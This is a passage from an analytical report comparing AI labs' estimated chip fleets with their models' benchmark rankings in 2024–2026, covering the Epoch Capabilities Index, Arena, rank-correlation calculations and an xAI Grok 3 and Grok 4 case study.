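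Singh and colleagues list Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, but not Anthropic, as the companies that benefited most from private testing. Any resulting bias would tend to favor companies with very large computing fleets over Anthropic, making compute rank and model rank look more closely related than they are. OpenAI's place on the list is open to dispute, since LMArena says that in early 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

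Chinese developers face a different problem, because many of them publish their models' weights and Arena has stopped showing many open models to voters. By Singh and colleagues' count, Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open models. The Bradley-Terry method compares models through shared opponents, so a model that stops receiving votes can end up with an unreliable score.

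LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and permanent publication of every score.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

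The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve as Arena, but in place of opponents it has benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with graded results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

performance(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

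WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If a model scores 59% on WeirdML but only 48% on ARC-AGI, its WeirdML score implies an ECI of 150 and its ARC-AGI score implies 145. ARC-AGI is more informative near this level because its slope is steeper. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, the ARC-AGI score gets about seven times as much weight, and the combined estimate is about 145.6.

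Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Two models can be compared without being run on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. This solves the problem that leading models eventually all score close to 100% on any individual benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

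The ECI doesn't use training compute, the developer's name or the release date as inputs, so if it rises with training compute, that will be a finding about the models and not something built into the score. The ECI also leaves out Arena-style ratings, because it needs scores between 0 and 1, so Arena and the ECI provide largely separate evidence.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind. They acknowledged that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and DeepMind were optimizing for different things. A developer's place in the ranking therefore depends partly on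 which benchmarks it uses.

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it at 166 on the general index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. An index with more programming tests and fewer mathematics tests could have put Anthropic first.

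### How precise the ECI is

Epoch AI's index for August 2026 ranked Claude Fable 5 first at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 1.5 points is less than six weeks of progress, while Fable 5's interval covers more than five months. The scores were too close and uncertain to show whether Anthropic or OpenAI had the better model that month, but they did place both above xAI, whose Grok 4.6 had an interval that ended at 158.3.

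Rankings of developers in 2023 and 2024 are less precise and deserve less confidence. The interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Before reasoning models, the leading score was rising by only about 6 points a year, so that interval covers about a year and a half of progress.

Epoch AI produced these intervals by repeatedly resampling its data. It has since switched to a Bayesian method, which directly calculates a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Such comparisons are better than checking whether two intervals overlap, which is too strict a test, as with the fleet estimates.

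Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra 169 and Fable 5.1 166. Lee had earlier given them 166 and 164. Both scores rose and the models' order stayed the same, but comparing one model's old score with another's new one would be a mistake.

### Training for the test

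A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the kinds of tasks the benchmark contains, without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI lists this as a weakness of its index, the ECI, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far those developers, many of them Chinese, are behind. Developers may also report only their best results. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards.

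One way to look for this kind of tuning is to compare scores on public tasks with scores on tasks the developers haven't seen. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, did this for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Of the five models it shows, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored highest on the public version (86.0%) and Fable 5 lowest (78.6%). On Mercor's own held-out tasks, Fable 5 came first (65.3%) and Grok 4.6 third (61.8%). The rank correlation between the two versions is -0.2, so the public ranking didn't help predict the held-out one.

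Lower scores alone would not be suspicious, since Mercor's tasks may be harder. The change of order is more worrying, but the top four public scores were within 1.5 points of each other, so their order meant little. Most of the reversal comes from Fable 5, which lost 13 points while the other models lost 23 to 27. Tuning could explain that, but so could a difference between the two sets of tasks that happened to suit Fable 5. Two other Anthropic models were among those that fell furthest, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals.

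Leaderboards have begun to keep more of their questions private. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* (Linford, 2026) reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had made 60% of the tests in its Intelligence Index private. This makes it much harder for developers to train on the actual questions, although they can still train on similar tasks.

### Leaderboards and graded work in November 2026

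Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, but much professional work is hard to grade. Epoch AI therefore gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although Astra was then three points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

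The disagreement was much larger in the next round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were roughly tied at the top of the ECI. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in the test met the employee standard.

This is a small test. The October round had 11 tasks with one attempt at each, and if the November round was the same size, 17 points is less than two tasks. The tasks also came from a single organization. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether models with equal ECI scores are equally useful.

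The Remote Labor Index is a broader test of the same kind, made up of real freelance projects in fields like architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with one that a paid professional produced, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November, compared with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

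That comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because GPT-6 Astra was no longer OpenAI's best model by the middle of the month. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, which tied with GPT-6 Astra on the ECI in October, also scored about 21%, so those two models are about equal on both the benchmarks and the freelance projects. The difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra therefore partly reflects their release dates, and it isn't clear how GPT-6.2 Astra would compare.

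An earlier set of results gives a fairer test, since all three models came out within seven weeks of each other. The Center for AI Safety measured success rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also came first on the ECI, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by only about 4 points on the ECI, although its success rate was two and a half times as high.

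Anthropic doesn't lead every test of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, SemiAnalysis's new benchmark, although they considered the model bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields where SemiAnalysis expects the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology, law and finance. It leaves out fields such as government and real estate. As with the ECI, the leader depends partly on what the designers chose to include.

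### Release dates and unreleased models

The leader can also change just because developers release models at different times. Suppose two developers both improve by 14 ECI points a year and each releases a model every three months, with the releases evenly staggered. Whichever developer released last will be 1.75 points ahead, and the lead will change hands every six weeks even though neither developer is really better.

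On October 29, 2026, Linford reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the revised Intelligence Index, with a score of 59. By November 17 it had fallen to third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The October ranking would have supported the ownership claim, since Google owns the most chips. The November ranking would not have, because Anthropic, which developed Fable 5.2, rents nearly all of its chips.

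The lead changed even faster on AA-3D, where people judge interactive 3D scenes. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) had Fable 5.2 in first place on November 10, and a week later Artificial Analysis had GPT-6.2 Astra ahead with 1,318. Comparing developers over several releases, or measuring how far behind the frontier each new model was at release, avoids much of this problem.

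Public leaderboards don't include the best models. Arena publishes scores only for publicly available models, and Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The gap probably varies among developers, since one company may release a model within weeks while another spends months testing it or keeps it for its own research.

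This affects the fleet claim in particular, because the estimate of a lab's fleet includes the chips used to train unreleased models, while the leaderboard leaves those models out. A lab that holds back its best models will therefore seem to get less from its compute than it does. Without public scores for internal models, nobody outside the companies can correct for this or tell which company it hurts most.

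### The standings in late 2026

The newest Arena ranking available for this report comes from the marketing software company Improvado and covers only Arena's leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks with tools. It predates the release of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the order may have changed.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Leading models | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | October 23 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both 169 | Anthropic and OpenAI tied |
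| ECI | November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied | Anthropic and OpenAI tied |
| Arena, agents only | Before the November releases | Claude Fable 5.1, with error bars overlapping GPT-6 Astra's | Anthropic, narrowly |
| Intelligence Index | October 29 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| Intelligence Index | November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2, then GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 at 82%, against 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic |
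| GDPx | November 26 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

The ECI is the best of these measures for ranking developers over several years, because it goes back to 2023, comes with intervals and doesn't use compute as an input. Those intervals are wide enough that it makes sense to treat two current models less than about 3 points apart as tied. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied by that standard in both October and November. The fleet estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI first and Anthropic third. With those estimates, Spearman's coefficient changes by 0.2 depending on which of the two is placed at the top of the model ranking.

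## Compute rank set against model rank for five developers

According to the fleet claim, the labs with the most chips should have the best models. The correlations below are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's fleet estimates and capability scores. They range from 0.6 to 0.9 at the four main dates, but five developers are too few to rule out chance, and the result depends heavily on the day chosen.

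The table gives each developer's highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score among models released by each date. The first four columns come from one version of the index, which Epoch AI accessed on September 1, 2026. The November column comes from later versions. *The Epoch Brief* for November 11 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the new Bayesian method changed scores by only about a point on average, so the columns are roughly comparable.

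| Developer | End of 2024 | June 30, 2025 | End of 2025 | August 13, 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142.7 (o1) | 147.5 (o3-pro) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | About 174 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 135.2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 145.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | At least 166 (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Anthropic | 134.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 143.0 (Claude Opus 4) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
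| xAI | 130.8 (Grok-2) | 141.0 (Grok-3 mini) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) | At least 156 |
| Meta | 129.0 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) | At least 155 |

The order was the same at the first three dates: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta. By August 2026 Anthropic had moved from third to first, and the other four had kept their order.

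### The calculation

Spearman's coefficient for n developers is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is a developer's compute rank minus its model rank, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. With five developers, n(n² − 1) is 120, so the formula reduces to ρ = 1 − Σd² / 20.

At the end of 2024, DeepMind had the largest fleet by Epoch AI's median estimates, followed by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. Comparing that with the model ranking gives:

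| Developer | Compute rank | Model rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Half of the total comes from Meta.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other dates and adds the end of June 2026. The fourth column gives the share of the 120 possible orders that would agree at least this well by chance. The last column gives the result if OpenAI and DeepMind, which are nearly tied in both years, trade places in the compute ranking.

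| Models released by | Fleets at | ρ | Chance of at least this ρ | ρ with OpenAI and DeepMind swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | End of 2024 | 0.6 | 17.5% | 0.7 |
| June 30, 2025 | End of 2024 | 0.6 | 17.5% | 0.7 |
| End of 2025 | End of 2025 | 0.9 | 4.2% | 0.8 |
| June 30, 2026 | End of 2025 | 0.7 | 11.7% | 0.6 |
| August 13, 2026 | End of 2025 | 0.6 | 17.5% | 0.5 |

### What five developers can prove

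Of the 120 possible orders of five labs, 21 give a coefficient of 0.6 or higher, so a random ranking would do at least that well about one time in six. Only 5 orders give 0.9 or higher. That result narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold in a test that ignores the possibility of a negative relationship. Counting equally strong negative results doubles the probability to 8.3%, and then only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would pass.

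The rows also can't be pooled as five independent experiments, because the model order was identical in the first three and a lab's fleet at the end of one year is largely an expansion of its fleet a year earlier. The rows contain only two compute rankings and a few model rankings. It would also be a mistake to single out the 0.9 as the significant result, since it is the best of several attempts.

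None of this counts against the fleet claim. Even if fleet size strongly affected model quality, five labs with fleets within a factor of three of one another would often rank slightly differently by model than by fleet. With only five labs, the two rankings would have to be nearly opposite to refute the claim, and at these dates they weren't.

### Errors in the compute ranking

Swapping OpenAI and DeepMind moves each coefficient by 0.1. The swap is plausible for the end of 2024, when Epoch AI's alternative estimate puts OpenAI first. Anthropic and xAI were even closer that year, and swapping those two instead lowers the 0.6 coefficient to 0.5.

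Uncertainty about Meta's compute affects the coefficient more. If its AI lab's fleet at the end of 2024 was at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval, the lab would rank last in compute and the coefficient would be 0.9, while at the top of the interval it would rank first and the coefficient would be -0.1. The 2024 result therefore depends mostly on how Meta divided its chips between its AI lab and its advertising business, which outsiders can only guess. For the end of 2025, the same calculation gives a coefficient between 0.4 and 1.

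Averaging over all the errors at once, assuming they are independent and roughly lognormal as in the earlier comparison of fleets, gives an average coefficient of 0.57 for the end of 2024, 0.71 for the end of 2025 and 0.45 for August 2026. The 0.9 falls the most because it is near the maximum, so nearly any mistake in the compute ranking would have made the agreement look better than it was. Averaging removes most of the apparent improvement between 2024 and 2025.

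Spearman's coefficient ignores the size of the gaps between developers, which made the relationship look stronger than it was at the end of 2025. Meta's model rank was only one place below its compute rank, but its model scored 14 ECI points less than xAI's. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between ECI scores and the logarithm of fleet size, which takes those gaps into account, fell from 0.66 at the end of 2024 to 0.52 at the end of 2025, and was 0.54 in August 2026.

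### Which models and dates to count

The model ranking also involves choices, some of which make no difference. Leaving out OpenAI's Pro models doesn't change OpenAI's rank at any of the dates, though including them might seem unfair to the other developers because these models use extra computation on each answer.

Leaving out reasoning models reduces the coefficient for the end of 2024 from 0.6 to 0.2. OpenAI's o1 was then the only reasoning model among the five leaders, and it was 7.5 points ahead of Google's best model. OpenAI's best conventional model, a version of GPT-4o, scored 129.4, which would have put OpenAI fourth. OpenAI led that winter because it was first with a new training method. Its large fleet may have helped it find that method, which would partly support the fleet claim, but several labs had enough chips to train such a model.

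The choice of date makes the largest difference. On June 30, 2025, xAI was fourth. Nine days later it released Grok 4, which scored 146.9 and took second place, and the coefficient against end-2024 fleets fell from 0.6 to 0.1. In late September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Grok 4 by 0.02 points and pushed Google, the lab with the largest fleet, down to fourth. The coefficient fell to -0.1 and stayed there until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

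The coefficient changed even more abruptly in August 2026. On August 12, just after xAI released Grok 4.6, the coefficient was 0.1, and Google ranked last because its best model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro from February. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash the next day, which moved it to third and raised the coefficient to 0.6.

No developer's fleet had changed overnight. Google, xAI and Meta were within two points of one another on both days, and differences that small mean little. If models within two points count as tied, and tied developers share the average of their ranks, the coefficient is 0.58 on both days. The August result is therefore better supported than it looks, as long as the order of the bottom three is ignored.

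A daily average is a fairer summary than a few selected dates. Comparing each day's best released models with the fleets at the end of the previous year gives an average coefficient of about 0.4 for 2025 and about 0.8 for January 1 to August 13, 2026. The 2025 average is well below the 0.6 found at the end of both June and December, because those dates miss the months when xAI and Anthropic were ahead of Google. The 2026 average is higher partly because OpenAI led until June.

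Anthropic may have taken the lead before June. Mantell and Stewart give Claude Mythos Preview a score of 165 on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5. Both models are from April 2026. Mythos Preview isn't in the general data used here. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score, and models with restricted access can be harder to test. If Mythos Preview was also the best general model, the coefficient that spring was about 0.7 rather than 0.9.

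Revisions to the index can also reorder models with close scores. An earlier run by Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.55, and the version used here scores it at 154.98. That difference is larger than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that gap determined whether Anthropic or Google ranked second in late February 2026.

### The lag between chips and models

Models should be compared with the fleets that labs had while developing them, but it is uncertain how many months back that is.

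The first delay comes between buying a chip and switching it on. Epoch AI assumes this takes between half a quarter and two quarters. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. Problems with a new product can lengthen the delay. Overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025. The fleet estimates are meant to count only working chips, so they already allow for this delay.

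After that, the lab has to train the model, which takes roughly three to five months for a large run, and then do post-training and safety testing. Experiments come before all of this. So a lag of six months to a year between a fleet and the models trained on it seems reasonable, though it will be shorter when a lab only gives an existing model more post-training.

On that basis, comparing mid-2025 models with end-2024 fleets is about right. The 0.9 for the end of 2025 is harder to defend, because it compares models with fleets on the same date. OpenAI added more than three quarters of its end-2025 compute during that year, and some of it must have arrived too late to be used for GPT-5.2. Using end-2024 fleets instead gives 0.6, but a one-year lag is at the long end of the plausible range.

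The mid-2025 fleets would be the best match. Epoch AI's tables have no figures for that date, but if each fleet grew at a steady rate through the year, OpenAI and DeepMind each had about 820,000 H100e at mid-year, Anthropic and Meta each had about 500,000, and xAI had the least. If the near-ties are treated as ties, the coefficient for end-2025 models is about 0.8.

The 0.6 correlation compares the August 2026 models with fleets from the end of 2025, about seven and a half months earlier, which is a sensible lag. Using end-2024 fleets instead lowers the correlation to 0.1. Fleet sizes from that far back are evidently a poor guide to who is ahead now, which is unsurprising because all five fleets grew at least threefold in 2025.

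The model order didn't change between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so the December 2024 model ranking correlates more strongly with the ranking of labs' chip fleets a year later (0.9) than with the fleet ranking at the time (0.6). The later chips can't have improved models that were already out. One explanation is that a good model helps a lab pay for more chips, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic.

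But measurement error would explain it equally well. The two compute rankings differ only in that OpenAI passed DeepMind and Anthropic passed Meta. Under the same assumptions about errors, there is about a 40% chance that OpenAI was already ahead of DeepMind at the end of 2024, and a slightly lower chance that Anthropic was already ahead of Meta. The data can't show whether compute produced the good models or the other way around.

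A more demanding test is whether the labs whose fleets grew fastest in 2025 improved most afterward, as they should have if the fleet claim is right. Anthropic fits very well, since its estimated fleet grew 5.7-fold, the most of the five, and its models then went from third to first. But xAI's fleet grew the least, about threefold, and xAI still gained more ECI points by August 2026 than OpenAI or Google did. Across all five labs, the rank correlation between fleet growth in 2025 and the gain in ECI over the next seven and a half months is 0.3. A correlation at least that high would occur by chance a third of the time.

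Even Anthropic's growth figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI estimated the company's 2024 fleet from spending and its 2025 fleet from power. If the 2025 estimate also came from spending, growth would be closer to 3.4-fold, and Anthropic would be near the bottom of the list.

### The labs that are out of place

Meta is the most persistent exception, ranking lower in models than in compute at all four main dates. Without Meta, the other four labs were in the same order on both lists at the end of 2025. xAI ranked one place higher in models than in compute each time, but this mostly follows from Meta's lower model rank, since another lab had to be fourth if Meta was fifth.

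Anthropic was the exception in 2026, with a model rank two places above its compute rank in both June and August. Its model rank had been one place higher in the first two comparisons and equal to its compute rank at the end of 2025. If Anthropic is left out, the compute and model ranks of the other four developers match exactly at the end of June 2026. OpenAI's and Google's model ranks were never more than one place from their compute ranks at these dates.

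Converting both rankings into time shows how large the exceptions are. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, which gives a rough date for when it was the size of each rival's. The ECI data show when OpenAI first released a model at least as good as each rival's best. The table gives the delays in months, as of December 31, 2025.

| Developer | Fleet behind OpenAI's | Best model behind OpenAI's |
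|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Meta | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| xAI | 8.3 | 8.5 |

The agreement for Google and xAI is so close that some of it must be luck. xAI was less than three months behind when it released Grok 4, and the delay grew to eight and a half months because it released nothing better for the rest of the year. The fleet estimates are also uncertain by several months for most of the labs. Still, labs that were a few months behind in compute were usually a few months behind in models.

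Meta doesn't fit the pattern, because its fleet was four to five months behind OpenAI's but its best model scored lower than o1-mini, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. No plausible error in the fleet estimate could explain this. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, Meta's AI lab would have had about as many chips as xAI, whose best model scored 14 points higher. Llama 4's weak performance was therefore not due to a shortage of chips. By August 2026, Meta had a new series of models, called Muse, and was only about six months behind OpenAI.

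Anthropic's rise is harder to judge in these terms because its fleet was growing quickly at the time and there are no comparable compute estimates after December 2025. Its models went from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead, with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute on the end-2025 figures. If its fleet had overtaken DeepMind's by the time it trained Fable 5, its model rank would be only one place above its compute rank, and the June coefficient would be 0.9 instead of 0.7.

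### Late 2026

The scores for November 2026 are incomplete. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra later roughly tied that record. Gemini 4 Argon had 166 in October, but Google has since released stronger models. xAI and Meta also have new models, but the table includes only the scores they had reached by August.

With Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, the coefficient against end-2025 fleets could range from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the order of the other three and how the tie is broken. If Google is third, the range narrows to 0.6 to 0.9. The fleet data are also nearly a year old, and the compute order may have changed since.

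Small gaps between the top models' scores may be more reliable than they used to be. Using the new Bayesian method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart estimated a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although both scores rounded to 169. They estimated a 99% probability that Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored about three points lower. With similar comparisons for all five developers, an analysis could average over errors in the model ranking as well as in the compute ranking.

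Compute rank matches model rank less closely on other indexes. In October, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta's new model scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Google's model at 59. If those scores come from the same version of the index, and Astra was still OpenAI's best model on it, the order was Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI. The rank correlation between that order and the labs' end-2025 compute fleets is -0.2.

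The coefficient was 0.4 after Anthropic's and OpenAI's November releases overtook Google's model on that index. By then Meta, which had the second-smallest fleet of the five at the end of 2025, had risen from a distant last place to within three points of Google.

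## xAI: Grok 3 and Grok 4 on the Colossus cluster

xAI offers the best-documented test of the training-run claim. It joined the field late, put much of its compute into one cluster and talked openly about its chips. Between December 2024 and July 2025, its best model went from 12 points behind OpenAI's on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to a virtual tie. No Grok model has led the index, though.

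### Building Colossus

xAI says outsiders told it that a cluster like Colossus would take 24 months. It built the first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. Its timeline has 276 days between breaking ground in May 2024 and reaching full scale in February 2025, so about two months must have passed between the two phases. The first phase was therefore ready around September 2024, and the second began around November. Most of Grok 3's pretraining probably ran on the first 100,000 chips.

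The company's page gives the final total as 200,000 GPUs in one place and 180,000 in another, and calls them all H100s. The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, which draws on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, lists about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the two are interchangeable for estimating FLOP.

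### Grok 3

At the start of January 2025, Musk announced that Grok 3 had finished pretraining with ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Grok 3 at about 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 3 is about 50% higher, at 4.6 × 10^26.

The hardware is consistent with both figures. If 100,000 H100s ran for 120 days, from early September to the start of January, they would perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization and 4.6 × 10^26 at 45%. Either figure would be a record, because Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP. Its training compute was roughly 8 to 12 times Epoch AI's much rougher estimate for GPT-4o.

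xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 as a family of four models, full-sized and mini, with and without reasoning. The launch went well. An early version under the code name "Chocolate" took first place on Arena with a score near 1400, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash and several versions of GPT-4, as Weights & Biases' *xAI Unveils Grok 3* reported. *Grok 3 Scales Up* took the new models as a sign that spending more compute on training was still a viable way to build more capable AI. On Arena's evidence, Musk's forecast of July 2024 that Grok 3 would be the most powerful AI in the world had come true, two months late.

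The benchmark charts were more contentious. xAI reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% and Grok 3 mini 90.8% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students, both ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. But xAI had let its models answer each question 64 times and graded only the most common answer, a method called cons@64. This can raise scores a great deal. For example, a model that answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts, with its mistakes spread over many different wrong answers, will nearly always get that question right under cons@64.

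Data Phoenix reported that, with one attempt per question, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82%, compared with 86.6% for o3-mini at its high setting. This reversed the order in xAI's chart. xAI's defenders replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though LatestLY (2025) notes that those compared OpenAI's own models with one another. The precedent makes xAI's chart less unusual, but the comparison was still unfair because the apparent lead came from inference compute. Any developer could have achieved a similar gain by running its model 64 times on each question.

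Grok 3 scores 139.1 on the ECI, close enough to count as a tie with both Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) and GPT-4.5 (137.6), which OpenAI released later the same month. It trails o1 (142.7), which had been out since December, by a little more. The largest known training run to that date therefore produced a model that was close to the front but probably not first.

Grok 3 mini scores 141.0 on the same version of the index, although Epoch AI's page *Grok-3 mini* gives 140. A two-point lead is too small to show that the smaller model was better. Still, both models came from the same company at about the same time, and under the training-run claim the larger one should have a clear advantage. Weights & Biases attributed the mini model's higher scores in mathematics and coding to longer training and noted that the full model was still in training at launch. Grok 3 also ranked below its mini version,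 o1 and one of two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test run by Epoch AI, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

### Grok 4

*Grok 4* (2025), xAI's July 9 launch announcement for its next model, describes using the full 200,000-chip cluster for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute xAI had used before. Earlier reasoning models had received far less reinforcement learning than pretraining. Besides adding compute, xAI gathered problems with checkable answers in many fields beyond mathematics and coding, and it credits new infrastructure and algorithms with making the training six times as efficient.

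Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running the entire cluster for 51 days. At about $2 per H100-hour, that comes to $490 million. A second method, which adds chip depreciation and electricity costs, gives the same median. Training used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI warns that these figures rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague".

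Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known run. To reach that total in 246 million H100-hours with 16-bit arithmetic, xAI would have needed 57% utilization. That would be exceptionally good for any lab and surprising for a run with so much reinforcement learning. With 8-bit arithmetic, 29% would be enough. Either the FLOP estimate or the H100-hours estimate could easily be off by half.

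Musk's number is much harder to believe. He said at the launch that Grok 4 had received 100 times as much training as Grok 2, and his co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as any rival model, R&D World reported. A hundred times Grok 2's training compute would be 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If all 200,000 chips had run at full theoretical 16-bit speed from the launch of Grok 3 to the launch of Grok 4, they would have performed only about 2.4 × 10^27. Musk was probably multiplying two tenfold increases that measured different things, pretraining for Grok 3 and reinforcement learning for Grok 4. Ba's claim could only have been a guess, because rivals don't publish how much reinforcement learning they do.

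Grok 4's base model doesn't seem to be larger than Grok 3's. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that the 6 trillion parameters Musk announced for Grok 5 would double the base of both models. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives Grok 4 only 1.7 trillion parameters, so the absolute size is in doubt. If the two models had bases of the same size, most of Grok 4's gain of nearly 8 ECI points over Grok 3 came from post-training.

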